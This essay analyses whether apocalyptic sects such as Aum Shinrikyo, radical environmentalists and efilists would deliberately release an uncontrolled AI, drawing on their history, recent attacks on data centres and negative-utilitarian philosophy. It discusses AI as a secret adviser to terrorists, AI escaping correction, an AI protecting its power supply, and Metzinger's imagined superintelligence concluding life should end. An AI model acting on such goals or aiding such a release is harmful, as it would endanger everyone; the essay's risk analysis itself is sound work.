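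The attack has killed 14 people. The Japan Times (2020) reported that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996, and that the fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died in March 2020 after the gas left her bedridden with severe brain damage. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives the same total and more than 6,000 injured. Older accounts give 11, 12 or 13 deaths. The Public Security Intelligence Agency still listed 13 in its account of the 25th anniversary because it counted victims through benefit payments. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in July 2018. Successor groups remain active, and CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported that Aum had reformed under a new name and sworn off violence.

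### Would an AI adviser have made the difference?

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary and the study's lead author, blamed the biological programme's failure largely on a lack of practical skill. Endo knew viruses rather than bacteria. According to CNAS, Danzig said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

Aum's organisation made matters worse. A small circle of leaders did most of the important work, which kept it secret but cut them off from other people's skills. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, who controlled the money but could not judge the science.

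Researchers draw different lessons from this. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, emphasised that money, dedicated staff and strong motivation had not been enough. Bleek agrees that killing large numbers of people with a biological weapon is harder than popular accounts suggest, but attributes Aum's failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A better-run group might get further. Danzig and colleagues were struck by how long Aum kept trying. Nakagawa told them that Aum would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years.

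If Nakagawa was right, Aum lacked time, and an AI adviser might have saved it some. According to the study, as quoted by Fox News, terrorists need time for trial and error, and trial and error brings risk. A group that makes fewer mistakes can finish sooner, perhaps before the police arrive. An AI could also make it easier to get expert help while keeping a plan secret. Aum's leaders could not consult an expert without telling another person about their plans, whereas a group running its own copy of a model could ask it anything without involving anyone else.

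Written advice from an AI still wouldn't give a group practice in a laboratory, and an honest assessment of a failing project would be useless if nobody dared to show it to the leader. According to Bleek, after years of failure with biological weapons, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. He might have dismissed sound advice from an AI as well, or asked it only for advice he wanted to hear.

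Releasing an AI would have required Aum's members to be competent only until the AI was running. But Aum was much better at buying complicated equipment than at making it work, and getting an AI to pursue a destructive goal for months without correction is also complicated.

Aum's persistence makes a release seem more likely. Aum kept going after failed attacks, accidents and arrests that would have discouraged most groups. Each new attempt at a biological weapon took months of labour and tons of material, while a group with a working copy of an AI could restart it after a failure with far less of both.

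A project built around an AI might also be easier to hide. Danzig and colleagues describe the police pursuit of Aum as remarkably lax, yet they found that just expecting a search seriously disrupted the sect's weapons work. After police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the sect dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. A few computers would be easier to move than a chemical plant, but a large data centre would not.

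### Suicide without murder, and murder without suicide

Heaven's Gate, an American group formed around a belief in UFOs, expected no human survivors on Earth. Its leaders, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, taught that the planet was about to be "recycled" and that a select few could escape by leaving their bodies and joining the crew of an alien spacecraft, which members believed was following the Hale-Bopp comet. In March 1997, 39 members took their own lives, but they did not try to kill anyone else or bring about the recycling. Their plan to escape did not depend on whether other people lived or died.

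Torres lists the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, in Uganda, among groups associated with mass suicide, but says that it murdered 778 people after a prophecy failed and members grew restless. As far as Torres describes the killings, they were a response to trouble inside the movement, not an attempt to end the world.

The Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, which Kallenborn and Ackerman class with Aum and Heaven's Gate, was an American far-right group. Its theology came from Christian Identity, a racist movement that, according to Torres, teaches that catastrophic violence must purify the world before Jesus returns. Like Aum's doctrine, this calls for mass killing but not for the death of the believers, who expect to be on Jesus's side when he returns.

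The Islamic State's prophecy is much more specific. According to Torres, its followers believed that their caliph was the eighth of twelve before the apocalypse, and that a Muslim army would defeat "Roman" forces, meaning the West, near the Syrian town of Dabiq. A third of the victorious army would then conquer Istanbul by supernatural means. After that, the Antichrist would appear and Jesus would descend in Damascus. The Islamic State was activist because it thought it had a role in starting these events, but the prophecy required it to provide an army and fight in a particular place. Most Muslims who expect the Mahdi reject the Islamic State.

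These cases fit Torres's 2016 observation that no notable group had combined suicide with omnicide. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that some believers accept the sacrifice of all physical life, but their examples don't contradict Torres, because Aum expected to survive and Heaven's Gate killed only its own members. This support is limited, since their article analyzes motives and doesn't systematically survey sects. It also doesn't cover groups that have formed since.

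There is a plausible reason why few groups want both to destroy the world and to escape it. People who want to destroy the world to renew it usually want someone to inherit the new one, typically themselves. Those who only want to escape it can do so without destroying it. To want both, a group would have to believe that the new world is purely spiritual and that everyone must die to reach it.

Aum's leader, Asahara, taught that killing people could improve their next life. If he had dropped the promise that members would survive, the same doctrine could have justified killing everyone, including Aum's members. Torres warns that the ideas that could form such an ideology already exist.

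### Would believers expect an AI to spare them?

An activist group that expects to survive has a reason to avoid releasing an uncontrolled AI, which might kill its own members along with everybody else. Aum took precautions to protect its members. Around the time of its botulinum attacks in 1990, Asahara told followers to attend a three-day seminar on the southern island of Ishigaki to escape a coming disaster, and about 1,000 people went. A poison sprayed in Tokyo would not reach Ishigaki, but a group that had given up control of an AI could not be sure that any place would be safe from it.

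However, Aum's larger plan was hardly safer for its members. Asahara wanted a third world war, and starting a nuclear war would not have protected a Japanese sect from it. Lifton told Shainberg that several former members had described the same vision to him, in which cities burn and fall into the sea while a small group of Aum practitioners meditates in a quiet corner. Aum taught that its members would survive because of their good karma and the sect's protection, and someone who believed that about a nuclear war could also believe it about an AI.

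The wish to survive is therefore less of a safeguard than it appears. It would deter a group that thought carefully about what an AI might do, but Aum was often careless. Its members repeatedly inhaled or spilled the substances they were making and carried on. A group might also underestimate the AI and expect it to stop once it had started the intended war. Of the four aims that Torres distinguishes, starting such a war is the closest to Aum's.

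The leader's position could be a stronger deterrent. Lifton told Shainberg that followers had to surrender themselves so completely that they merged with Asahara, who claimed control over their past, present and future lives. A leader with that much power over people has little reason to create an AI that nobody can control. He would probably prefer one that obeyed him, which would still be dangerous but would not count as a release.

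This could change if he was dying or the police were about to raid the group. Pressure had slowed Aum down for years, but the Tokyo attack was Asahara's response to an expected raid, and it replaced a much more ambitious plan for later that year. A leader who had prepared an AI for a chosen date might likewise release it early if he would otherwise lose it.

The other movements fit the scenario less well. Heaven's Gate had no use for a weapon. The Islamic State could use an AI as an ordinary tool of war, but an AI that killed both armies before they reached Dabiq would prevent the battle its prophecy predicts.

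### An AI in the role of a god

A movement could also come to see the AI itself as the power that will end the world. Its members might believe that a superintelligence is a god, or that God has chosen it to judge humanity. They wouldn't need a guarantee that the AI would spare them, because they would accept whatever it decided. They also wouldn't want to keep control of it, because they would believe a god shouldn't take orders from its worshippers. The prospect of losing control, which might deter a group like Aum, would therefore be a reason for them to release it.

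Torres considers a related possibility, in which the AI holds the religious belief. An intelligent machine could in principle have any goal, so one could believe that God wants it to purify the Earth of humanity. But believers wouldn't need a religious AI, because they could interpret the actions of an AI with no religion as divine.

This kind of belief would also weaken the distinction between waiting for the end and causing it. An AI has to be built by people, unlike the returning Jesus whom Christians await or the spacecraft that the members of Heaven's Gate expected. People who thought their god would arrive as a machine could do a great deal to help it, and most of what they could do would be legal and harmless, such as studying computer science or giving money to research. Very few would go as far as freeing a dangerous AI. But for someone inclined to act, the next step would be much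 clearer than in a religion whose saviour arrives without human help.

The movements described above provide no precedent, because they relied on gods, aliens or armies. But Torres gives one reason to think that new ones will form. Drawing on the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer, Torres writes that apocalyptic ideologies tend to arise when a crisis threatens people's identity and dignity, when losing that identity is unthinkable to them, and when they see no ordinary human way out. Torres had climate change and the loss of species in mind, but rapid change caused by AI might affect some people in the same way, and AI would be an obvious candidate for the power behind the crisis.

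Worshipping an AI would not in itself make a group dangerous, any more than expecting the Mahdi does. People may also read too much into a crime when the suspect's group has an unusual creed. A charge of violence against a member does not establish guilt, and even a conviction would not show that the group meant to end the world. The case against Aum rests on courtroom evidence and its members' later accounts of their plans. Before 1995, the sect's actions were better warning signs than its beliefs. In 1993, neighbours of one of its buildings complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance raining down. According to Bleek, the police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

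## Would radical environmentalists release an AI?

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy the world so that a purer humanity could start again. A few radical environmentalists have wanted humanity, or at least industrial civilisation, to end so that other species could recover. Most environmentalists, including most radical ones, reject violence against people. But they share some premises with the few who don't, so it matters where their views differ.

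### From the value of nature to the end of humanity

The argument begins with biocentrism, the view that human beings have no more intrinsic value than other living things. Earth First!, a radical movement that began in the United States, explains its beliefs by saying that a rainforest deserves protection for its own sake, whether or not it contains a cure for cancer. The movement holds that every species has a right to exist, and that the well-being of the living world should come before the desires of any one species, including ours.

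The next premise is that human beings are destroying the biosphere, meaning all living things and their habitats. In 2016 Torres cited a 52 percent fall in wild vertebrate populations between 1970 and 2010, along with evidence that a sixth mass extinction had begun. (The 52 percent is an average across monitored populations, so it doesn't mean that half of all wild animals had vanished.) Torres argued that people would exterminate a species of cockroach that had caused this much damage, and a radical environmentalist could conclude that humanity deserves the same.

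Many environmentalists accept the first premise and nearly all accept some version of the second, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People feel free to exterminate cockroaches because they think a cockroach's life is worth almost nothing, but a biocentrist can't say that about cockroaches or people. To justify exterminating humanity, a biocentrist would also have to believe that the good of the biosphere outweighs the lives of the individuals in it, and that nothing less drastic would save the biosphere.

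The radical movement's own texts give little support to human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman connect extreme environmentalism with deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature apart from its usefulness to people. Its principles, which Best and Nocella reproduce in *Igniting a Revolution*, state that human and nonhuman flourishing both have value in themselves, and they allow people to reduce the diversity of life to satisfy vital needs. Earth First!'s *Earth First Statement of Principles and Membership Brochure* puts Earth first and humankind second in every decision, but it also predicts that people will be happier, healthier and more secure in a society that lives in harmony with nature, a prediction that assumes people survive.

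Some activists break the law but refuse to hurt anyone. The Earth Liberation Front, a network of anonymous saboteurs, set out to inflict economic damage on those who profit from destroying nature. Its guidelines require strict nonviolence and count property destruction as nonviolent, though that classification is questionable for arson, which the group has used.

### Voluntary extinction

A person can believe that humanity should go extinct and still reject killing. Les U. Knight of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT), whose slogan is "May we live long and die out," took this position in the movement's first newsletter, *These EXIT Times* (1991). He wanted everyone to stop having children, live out their lives in peace and let the species disappear.

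Knight disowned anyone who tried to bring about extinction by other means, and wrote that killing people is immoral. He also thought killing them wouldn't work. Wars damage other species, and afterwards both winners and losers have more children. Epidemics strengthen a species if enough members survive, and with more than five billion people alive he knew of no disease that could kill them all. Just to stop the population from growing, a disease would have had to kill more than 260,000 people every day.

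He didn't expect humans to die out in his lifetime, and he counted each person who decided against having children as a success. A movement that measures success this way has no reason to hurry or to use a weapon.

The newsletter includes a half-joking scale, the "Eco Depth Gauge", with nine increasingly severe statements. Readers go down until they disagree, then back up one level. The mildest statement treats the planet as a valuable tool that people should look after. Further down are statements that wilderness deserves to exist whether or not people benefit from it, that wild animals have a stronger claim to the planet than we do, and that humanity should be phased out, which is where VHEMT stops. The next statement calls for a painless extermination, and the last for a horrible illness from outer space. To move from phasing out to extermination, a person has to give up the rule against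 killing, which doesn't depend on how much they value nature, even though the gauge makes extermination look like a slightly deeper form of the same belief.

Knight's views on coercion are not entirely consistent. *Population Bomb Scare*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against environmental regulation, reports that he rejects coercion but has called China's former one-child policy a "tremendous success". Still, approving of a limit on births is very different from wanting people to die.

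### Forced extinction

The Gaia Liberation Front gave up the rule against killing. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote its manifesto, which calls humankind an "alien species", a "virus" and a "cancer". The front supported voluntary efforts but considered them far too slow. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline*, the front proposed using genetically engineered viruses to eradicate humanity.

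It is hard to know how seriously anyone meant this. The Church of Euthanasia, a group that opposes having children and whose protests drew on the absurdist art movement Dada, listed the front as a sister organisation alongside VHEMT. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention no attack by the front, and one person could have written its manifesto.

In 1989 an article in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The article gave our species an obscene Latin name, so it was probably at least partly a joke. But it required the virus to be "absolutely species specific", because anything else would be "just another technological fix". That condition follows from biocentrism, since a weapon that also killed other animals would defeat its own purpose.

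The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola was more plainly serious. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote him as saying that he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitating "if it meant millions of people would die". Killing millions would be among the worst crimes in history, though unlike Torres's doomsday button, it would leave billions of people alive. Linkola's remark endorses mass killing, but it doesn't show that he wanted extinction.

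### The end of industry without extinction

Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society. He killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign from 1978 to 1996, according to Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*. According to GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), he argued that the industrial system had escaped human control and that people were badly suited to living in it. His complaint was largely about what technology does to people, and Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, objects to the common practice of calling him an environmentalist. But Kaczynski also advocated what he called a "wilderness religion", and some violent environmentalists share his hatred of technology.

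In a passage that Torres quotes, Kaczynski called for a revolution against "the economic and technological basis of the present society", which he said might be sudden or take decades, and might or might not be violent. He didn't set out to kill everyone, but most people now depend on industry for food, clean water and medicine, so ending it suddenly would kill an enormous number of them. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that ended civilisation. If someone with his views released an AI to end civilisation, knowing how many people would starve, it would be a deliberate release even if they regretted the deaths.

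### What violent environmentalists have done

The closest thing to an attempt to kill all of humanity for ecological reasons was a plot by two college students in Chicago, whom police arrested in 1972. They had founded a group called RISE. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, it wanted to wipe out the human race and let a few revolutionaries, whom it considered enlightened, start a new population. The students had grown disease-causing bacteria and planned to vaccinate their own members. Recruits informed the police before anyone fell ill, and the two founders later fled to Cuba. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that even a determined effort with traditional microbiology would be unlikely to produce a germ that could wipe out the species, so the plan had little chance of succeeding anyway.

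James Lee, acting alone and armed with a gun and explosives, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters just outside Washington on 1 September 2010. Torres recounts that he wanted the channel to broadcast programmes on how to "reverse human civilization" and wanted people to stop having babies, whom he called future pollution. After several hours of negotiation he aimed his gun at a hostage, and police snipers killed him. The hostages survived. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone on Earth. That is a guess, and Lee's demand for broadcasts is partial evidence against it, because it implies he still hoped to persuade people.

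The Individualists Tending to the Wild, an extremist network that emerged in 2011, chose much smaller targets than RISE but did much more harm. It attacked technology and the people who develop it. Lubrano reports that it killed a researcher in Mexico in 2011 and sent a parcel bomb in 2017 to the home of Óscar Landerretche, the head of the Chilean mining company Codelco. It claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined.

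### Why an AI would be a poor weapon for them

A group that wants to save the biosphere needs a weapon that leaves other species alive. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that RISE could not have used anything that left the Earth unable to support its revolutionaries. They also warn that a superintelligence could extract resources until the planet was unliveable, and that even one built only to calculate the digits of pi might cause a catastrophe in its search for resources. For a biocentrist, this would be far worse than leaving humanity alone, because the AI might wipe out the species that people had not.

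Radical environmentalists could instruct an AI to protect nature, but the AI would have to keep following that instruction after nobody could correct it. Unlike a sect bent on destruction, they would care what else the AI damaged. They would need an AI that could attack a chemical plant without poisoning the river beside it, and that would still make such judgements well long after they had died.

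RISE's members would have had another reason to hesitate before releasing an AI. They could hope to survive a disease by vaccinating themselves, but they would have had no similar protection against an AI.

Kaczynski's followers would have a different objection. *Back to Basics* (Lubrano, 2025) describes how *325*, an insurrectionary anarchist magazine, presents advanced technology as a single "mega-machine" that enslaves and alienates people. If an AI killed its makers and went on running power stations, mines and chip factories for its own purposes, the mega-machine would survive, and it would be further beyond human control than the technology Kaczynski opposed.

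### Attacks on AI companies in 2025 and 2026

People with these beliefs are much more likely to attack AI than to release it. AI runs in data centres, which take up land and use a great deal of electricity. Walsh (2026), in *Google data centers face backlash over Finland forest clearances*, reported that the felling of some 400,000 trees for Google's data centres had halted the work and prompted environmental reviews. Much of the opposition is peaceful. In November 2026 several hundred activists occupied the site of a planned Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam during a two-day protest across Europe, according to Digital Journal's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026).

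Far fewer people have turned to sabotage. In November 2025 anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at Meudon, in France. Lubrano reports that they accused its owner, the data centre company Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, saying it worked with developers of AI weapons used in Gaza. At the start of 2026 an anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe attacked power cables in Berlin and cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's data centres to protect the Earth and those who live on it, so its ecological motive still included protecting people.

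Three more cases followed within eight days in April 2026. On 3 April, police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old man who had called for the destruction of modern technological society and was allegedly preparing attacks inspired by Kaczynski. On 6 April, a man fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS" (Abrams 2026, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*). The shots hit neither Gibson nor his son.

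On 10 April a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to Lubrano, the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, reportedly carried a manifesto about the existential dangers of AI. He had allegedly written that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". If these reports are accurate, he attacked Altman because he feared what AI would do to humanity, and someone with that fear would be very unlikely to release an AI.

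The anger has continued. In September 2026 protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, found that the most common online threat was physical sabotage of data centres. Much of this anger has little to do with nature. The Soufan Center (2025) had already found people calling for data centres to be destroyed before the centres could destroy their livelihoods. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that constantly hearing that AI is inevitable can also make people desperate.

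It is unclear how much violence to expect from all this. GNET cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, but supporting violence in a survey is much easier than committing it. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns against treating hostile comments as evidence of a plan, and recommends looking for a specific target, reconnaissance and the ability to act. Lubrano thinks separate attackers are choosing similar targets rather than coordinating a campaign, and notes that most anarchist attacks in Europe damage property and that casualties are rare. Nobody has compiled a complete database, so the rate of increase is unknown.

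All of these attackers wanted less AI. Someone who burns the cables that supply a data centre is trying to switch AIs off, and would have to reverse their strategy to release one.

### Using a technology they hate

People often use technologies they oppose. GNET notes that anti-technology extremists spread their ideas on social media, and the man arrested in Rome allegedly ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, where he shared guides to 3D-printed weapons. The 1989 article that derided technological fixes also called for laboratory research. Such a group might also have technical skill, since according to Torres, well-educated, technologically literate men were the largest group in the Earth Liberation Front.

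A sense of urgency could overcome the remaining reluctance. The "painless extermination" statement on Knight's gauge starts, "Human extinction now or there won't be any later for this planet." Kaczynski similarly argued that the industrial system had better break down soon, because the larger it grew, the more disastrous its breakdown would be. Lubrano finds the same impatience behind recent attacks on infrastructure, which are meant to hasten the end of technological civilisation.

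The risk that an AI might consume the biosphere only deters people who think the biosphere will otherwise survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group believes the biosphere has a 5 percent chance of surviving another century of industry and a 20 percent chance of surviving an uncontrolled AI. The group might release the AI even though its members think the AI would probably ruin the planet.

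Kaczynski's followers might even see an AI's need for electricity as an advantage. If the AI brought down the world's power grids, it would eventually shut itself down along with the industry they hate, and the forests would remain. That would be close to ideal for them, though most groups that want to destroy civilisation would consider it a weakness in the plan. But the plan relies on the AI destroying its own power supply, and a capable AI with almost any lasting goal would have a reason to protect that supply.

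Radical environmentalists could also get much of what they wanted without releasing an AI. A group that wanted to black out a city could use an AI as a tool and keep the ability to stop it, which would be misuse but not a release. Giving up control would make sense only if they wanted an attack too large or too long for them to direct, or expected the police to arrest them before it was over.

Torres predicted in 2016 that ecological terrorism would become more likely as the environment deteriorated, especially if ecosystems collapsed suddenly. Ten years later Lubrano described an escalation, but the attackers in his account were trying to destroy technology or frighten the people behind it, not to wipe out humanity.

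Despair could also change what an environmentalist wants. Knight's newsletter describes a stage of "hopeless anger" on the way to accepting voluntary extinction. In this stage, people become cynical and misanthropic, and famines and epidemics no longer seem so bad to them. Knight treats it as a phase that people should move beyond. Someone who stayed in it might stop caring whether a weapon spared other species, and so lose the main ecological reason not to release an AI.

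## Would people who want to end suffering release an AI?

Some people want life to end because living beings suffer. Ecological extinctionists want humans gone so that other species can flourish, but someone who cares only about suffering may object even to a flourishing forest, because most animals in it die young. The best-known philosopher in this area, David Benatar of the University of Cape Town, argues that it is wrong to have children, but he opposes killing people. Most people who share his concern also reject violence, though in May 2025 a man with a more extreme version of these beliefs bombed a fertility clinic in California.

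### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar defends antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. His main argument, from his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, compares a situation in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists. He states the argument in four parts in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
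|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even if nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it |

In the right-hand column, "good" means better than the pain on the left, and "not bad" means no worse than the pleasure on the left. Never existing therefore has an advantage in the first row, while existing has none in the second, because there is nobody to miss the pleasure. Since coming into existence has a disadvantage and no advantage over never existing, Benatar concludes that it is always a harm, even for someone whose life would be almost entirely happy.

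The philosopher Thaddeus Metz objects that this can't follow until we know how much pain and pleasure the life contains. Benatar replies that the amounts make no difference to whether existence is a harm, because if a pleasure is no improvement on its absence, a larger pleasure is no improvement either. The inference is valid, so the argument depends on whether the bottom-right cell of the table is correct.

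Benatar defends that cell by arguing that it explains four judgements most people already make. We think there is a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. We find it odd to have a child for the child's own benefit, but not to refrain because the child would suffer. Parents can regret a suffering child's birth for the child's sake, but nobody can regret not having a happy child for the sake of that child, who never existed. We are sad about people who suffer far away, but we don't mourn the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited island.

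Metz explains the first judgement differently: people may create a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this merely restates the judgement. Benatar may be right about Metz's principle, but the four judgements are mostly about duty, reasons and regret. A person could accept all four and still think that one more happy person makes the world better.

### Starting a life and ending one

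The argument doesn't extend to killing, because it counts absent pleasure as "not bad" only if nobody is deprived of it. Someone who dies loses the pleasures they would otherwise have had, so in their case the absence is bad.

Benatar distinguishes between whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing, since "a life worth living" can mean either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that no lives are worth starting, though many are worth continuing. People who already exist usually have a very strong interest in staying alive, which only terrible suffering can outweigh, while someone who will never exist has no such interest. He considers a missing limb, for example, reason enough not to start a life but nowhere near reason enough to end one.

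In an essay for The Philosophical Salon, written after the clinic bombing, Benatar gives two reasons for opposing death as a solution. He argues that death is a serious harm, which parents make inevitable for every child they have, and that killing violates a person's right to decide when living has become worse than dying. He has repeatedly opposed violence in pursuit of antinatalism, and he would leave people legally free to have children, though he thinks having them is wrong. He wants humanity to die out only because people stop having children.

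The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry tested this with a story about Marzipan, the last guinea pig. The last human alive is dying, and Marzipan is healthy but will be miserable without care. Häyry expected Benatar to approve of painlessly killing Marzipan before the human dies. Benatar would approve if she were already suffering unspeakably, but thought killing her would be much harder to justify while she still had some normal life ahead.

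Some philosophers think Benatar's view doesn't support this restraint. Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that his premises lead to pro-mortalism, the view that it is better for sentient beings (those that can feel) to die sooner rather than later. Their argument relies partly on the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm the dead because nobody is left to be harmed. Benatar replies that his view might lead to pro-mortalism when combined with Epicurus's, but does not do so alone. Anyone who accepted Epicurus's view would also have to say that murder does not harm its victim, whatever they thought about having children.

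In *Better to Return Whence We Came*, Sullivan-Bissett later made a similar argument against the bleak picture of human life in Benatar's 2017 book. She concludes that if life is as bad as he claims, death would be better for most people. This conclusion depends on a very pessimistic premise and concerns only what would be good for a person. It doesn't give anyone else permission to kill, just as a surgeon who is certain that an operation would benefit a patient still needs the patient's consent.

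### From antinatalism to efilism

Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, is an online offshoot of antinatalism. It holds that all sentient life should end because it contains suffering. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, dates it to the late 2000s and finds that most of its followers gather around a few influencers. One popular influencer is a YouTuber who calls himself inmendham. According to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025), an efilist group on Reddit described DNA and the suffering of conscious beings as the greatest problem in the universe.

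A person who holds Benatar's position would have to change several beliefs to justify killing. Extending the concern from humans to all sentient beings is a small change, since Benatar already thinks it would be better if other species also became extinct. A much bigger change is to stop regarding death as a serious harm, or to decide that the suffering it prevents matters more, which leads to pro-mortalism. Someone who also rejects the principle that people may decide about their own lives can then approve of killing them. Even then, the person would need to believe that a real attempt would reduce suffering, although most violence increases it.

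The labels people use are a poor guide to whether they accept harming others. Pozzoli describes pro-mortalists as people who think it desirable to stop existing but oppose harming others, but Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, includes those who think deaths should come sooner whether or not the victims agree. Someone who uses the word online could mean either.

Efilists are divided over violence. The Reddit group had rules against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects its moderators partly wanted to avoid trouble with Reddit, which has since banned the group. Several prominent influencers have justified violence, played it down or openly called for it, and these calls often target pregnant women.

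Efilists also discuss a "big red button" that would end all sentient life at once. The idea dates back to at least 1892, when the French animal rights activist Marie Huot told an interviewer that she would blow up the whole universe, herself included, if she ever had the means. An imaginary button always works, and it can kill everyone before they feel anything. No real weapon is like that, so a person who says they would press the button may be expressing a view about whether life is worth its suffering, without wanting to hurt anybody.

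Efilism also differs from nihilism. The extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, cited by Baumgartner, points out that efilists believe in a moral duty to eliminate suffering, whereas nihilists deny any such duties. Violence without a moral aim is a separate problem. Efilists can, in principle, be persuaded by evidence that a plan would make suffering worse.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers were arguing about a similar button in the 1950s. Karl Popper had proposed that people should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. His proposal became known as negative utilitarianism, a name that now covers a family of theories that give priority to reducing suffering. In the strictest form, only suffering matters morally.

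In a short 1958 paper, *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart tested the strict form of the theory on an imaginary ruler, the "benevolent world-exploder", who has a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so a ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would have to use the weapon. Smart thought this would obviously be wicked and concluded that the theory must be wrong.

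Smart applied the same reasoning to single murders. A man will usually suffer more from future toothache and illness than from the brief pain of being stabbed in the back, so the strict theory implies that killing him would often be a kindness. According to Knutsson (2017), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already raised this problem in 1955 as an objection to his own moral theory.

The objection to the strict theory is hard to answer, and many philosophers respond by holding a weaker view. They may give suffering more weight than happiness without ignoring happiness. This avoids Smart's conclusion only if the future contains enough happiness to outweigh the suffering after weighting. Suppose, in invented units, that the rest of human history will contain 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. Under the strict theory, the ruler should destroy the world, because no suffering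 is better than 30 units. If suffering counts double, the total is 100 minus 60, or 40, and the world should go on. If it counts four times as much as happiness, the total is 100 minus 120, or -20, and the ruler should use the weapon.

Häyry (2023) tries a different repair in *Exit Duty Generator*. His version of negative utilitarianism recognises a need not to suffer and a need not to have one's autonomy crushed. When helping some beings would frustrate the needs of others, the theory requires no particular action and calls for a fuller ethical analysis. Killing people who want to live would frustrate their need for autonomy, so the theory doesn't require it. Several academic philosophers, including J. W. N. Watkins and Clark Wolf, have endorsed negative utilitarian views or similar ones, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative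 Utilitarian*.

Another response is to accept a side constraint, meaning a rule that forbids certain acts even when they would have the best results. Popper had proposed two further principles, toleration of the tolerant and opposition to tyranny, and Smart admitted that someone who blew up the world would presumably violate them. But he thought these principles mattered only because of their consequences. Tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer after the world ended. Smart's argument works only against people who value rules for their results, which excludes Benatar, who thinks that killing wrongs the victim whatever the consequences. A person who adopts such a constraint is no longer a pure utilitarian, but most people would regard that as a minor drawback.

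A more practical reply appeals to cooperation. Other people value many things besides the absence of suffering, and Knutsson notes that utilitarians of every kind have strong tactical reasons to accommodate them. Someone known to want everybody dead would struggle to recruit allies even for widely supported causes, such as pain relief or better treatment of farm animals. Smart's ruler needs no allies because the weapon is certain to work. Real people never have that certainty, so the reply is stronger as advice to them than as a defence of the theory.

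Knutsson argues that Smart's objection singles out the wrong theory. Under traditional utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the largest total of happiness minus suffering, with both weighted equally. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, the total would rise, so traditional utilitarianism would require the killing. This would be true even if the victims had been living in a paradise without suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a version of this problem in 1984, but philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's objection.

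Knutsson concludes that such arguments are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against the negative kind, so they give no reason to prefer the traditional theory. This seems right, but the arguments still count against both theories, and someone who believes in rights can reject both. Knutsson also finds the traditional theory's implications more objectionable, because killing to prevent harm is usually easier to justify than killing to create happiness. That is easier to accept for readers who share his belief that positive well-being doesn't exist, but most people don't share it.

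### Metzinger's benevolent machine

A human being decides to use the weapon in Smart's example. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Thomas Metzinger (2017), a German philosopher who works on consciousness, imagined an AI that reaches a similar conclusion by itself. He asks the reader to suppose that a superintelligence exists and is sincerely benevolent. It respects human interests and the values its makers gave it. People recognise it as a better moral thinker than they are, and they rely on its advice.

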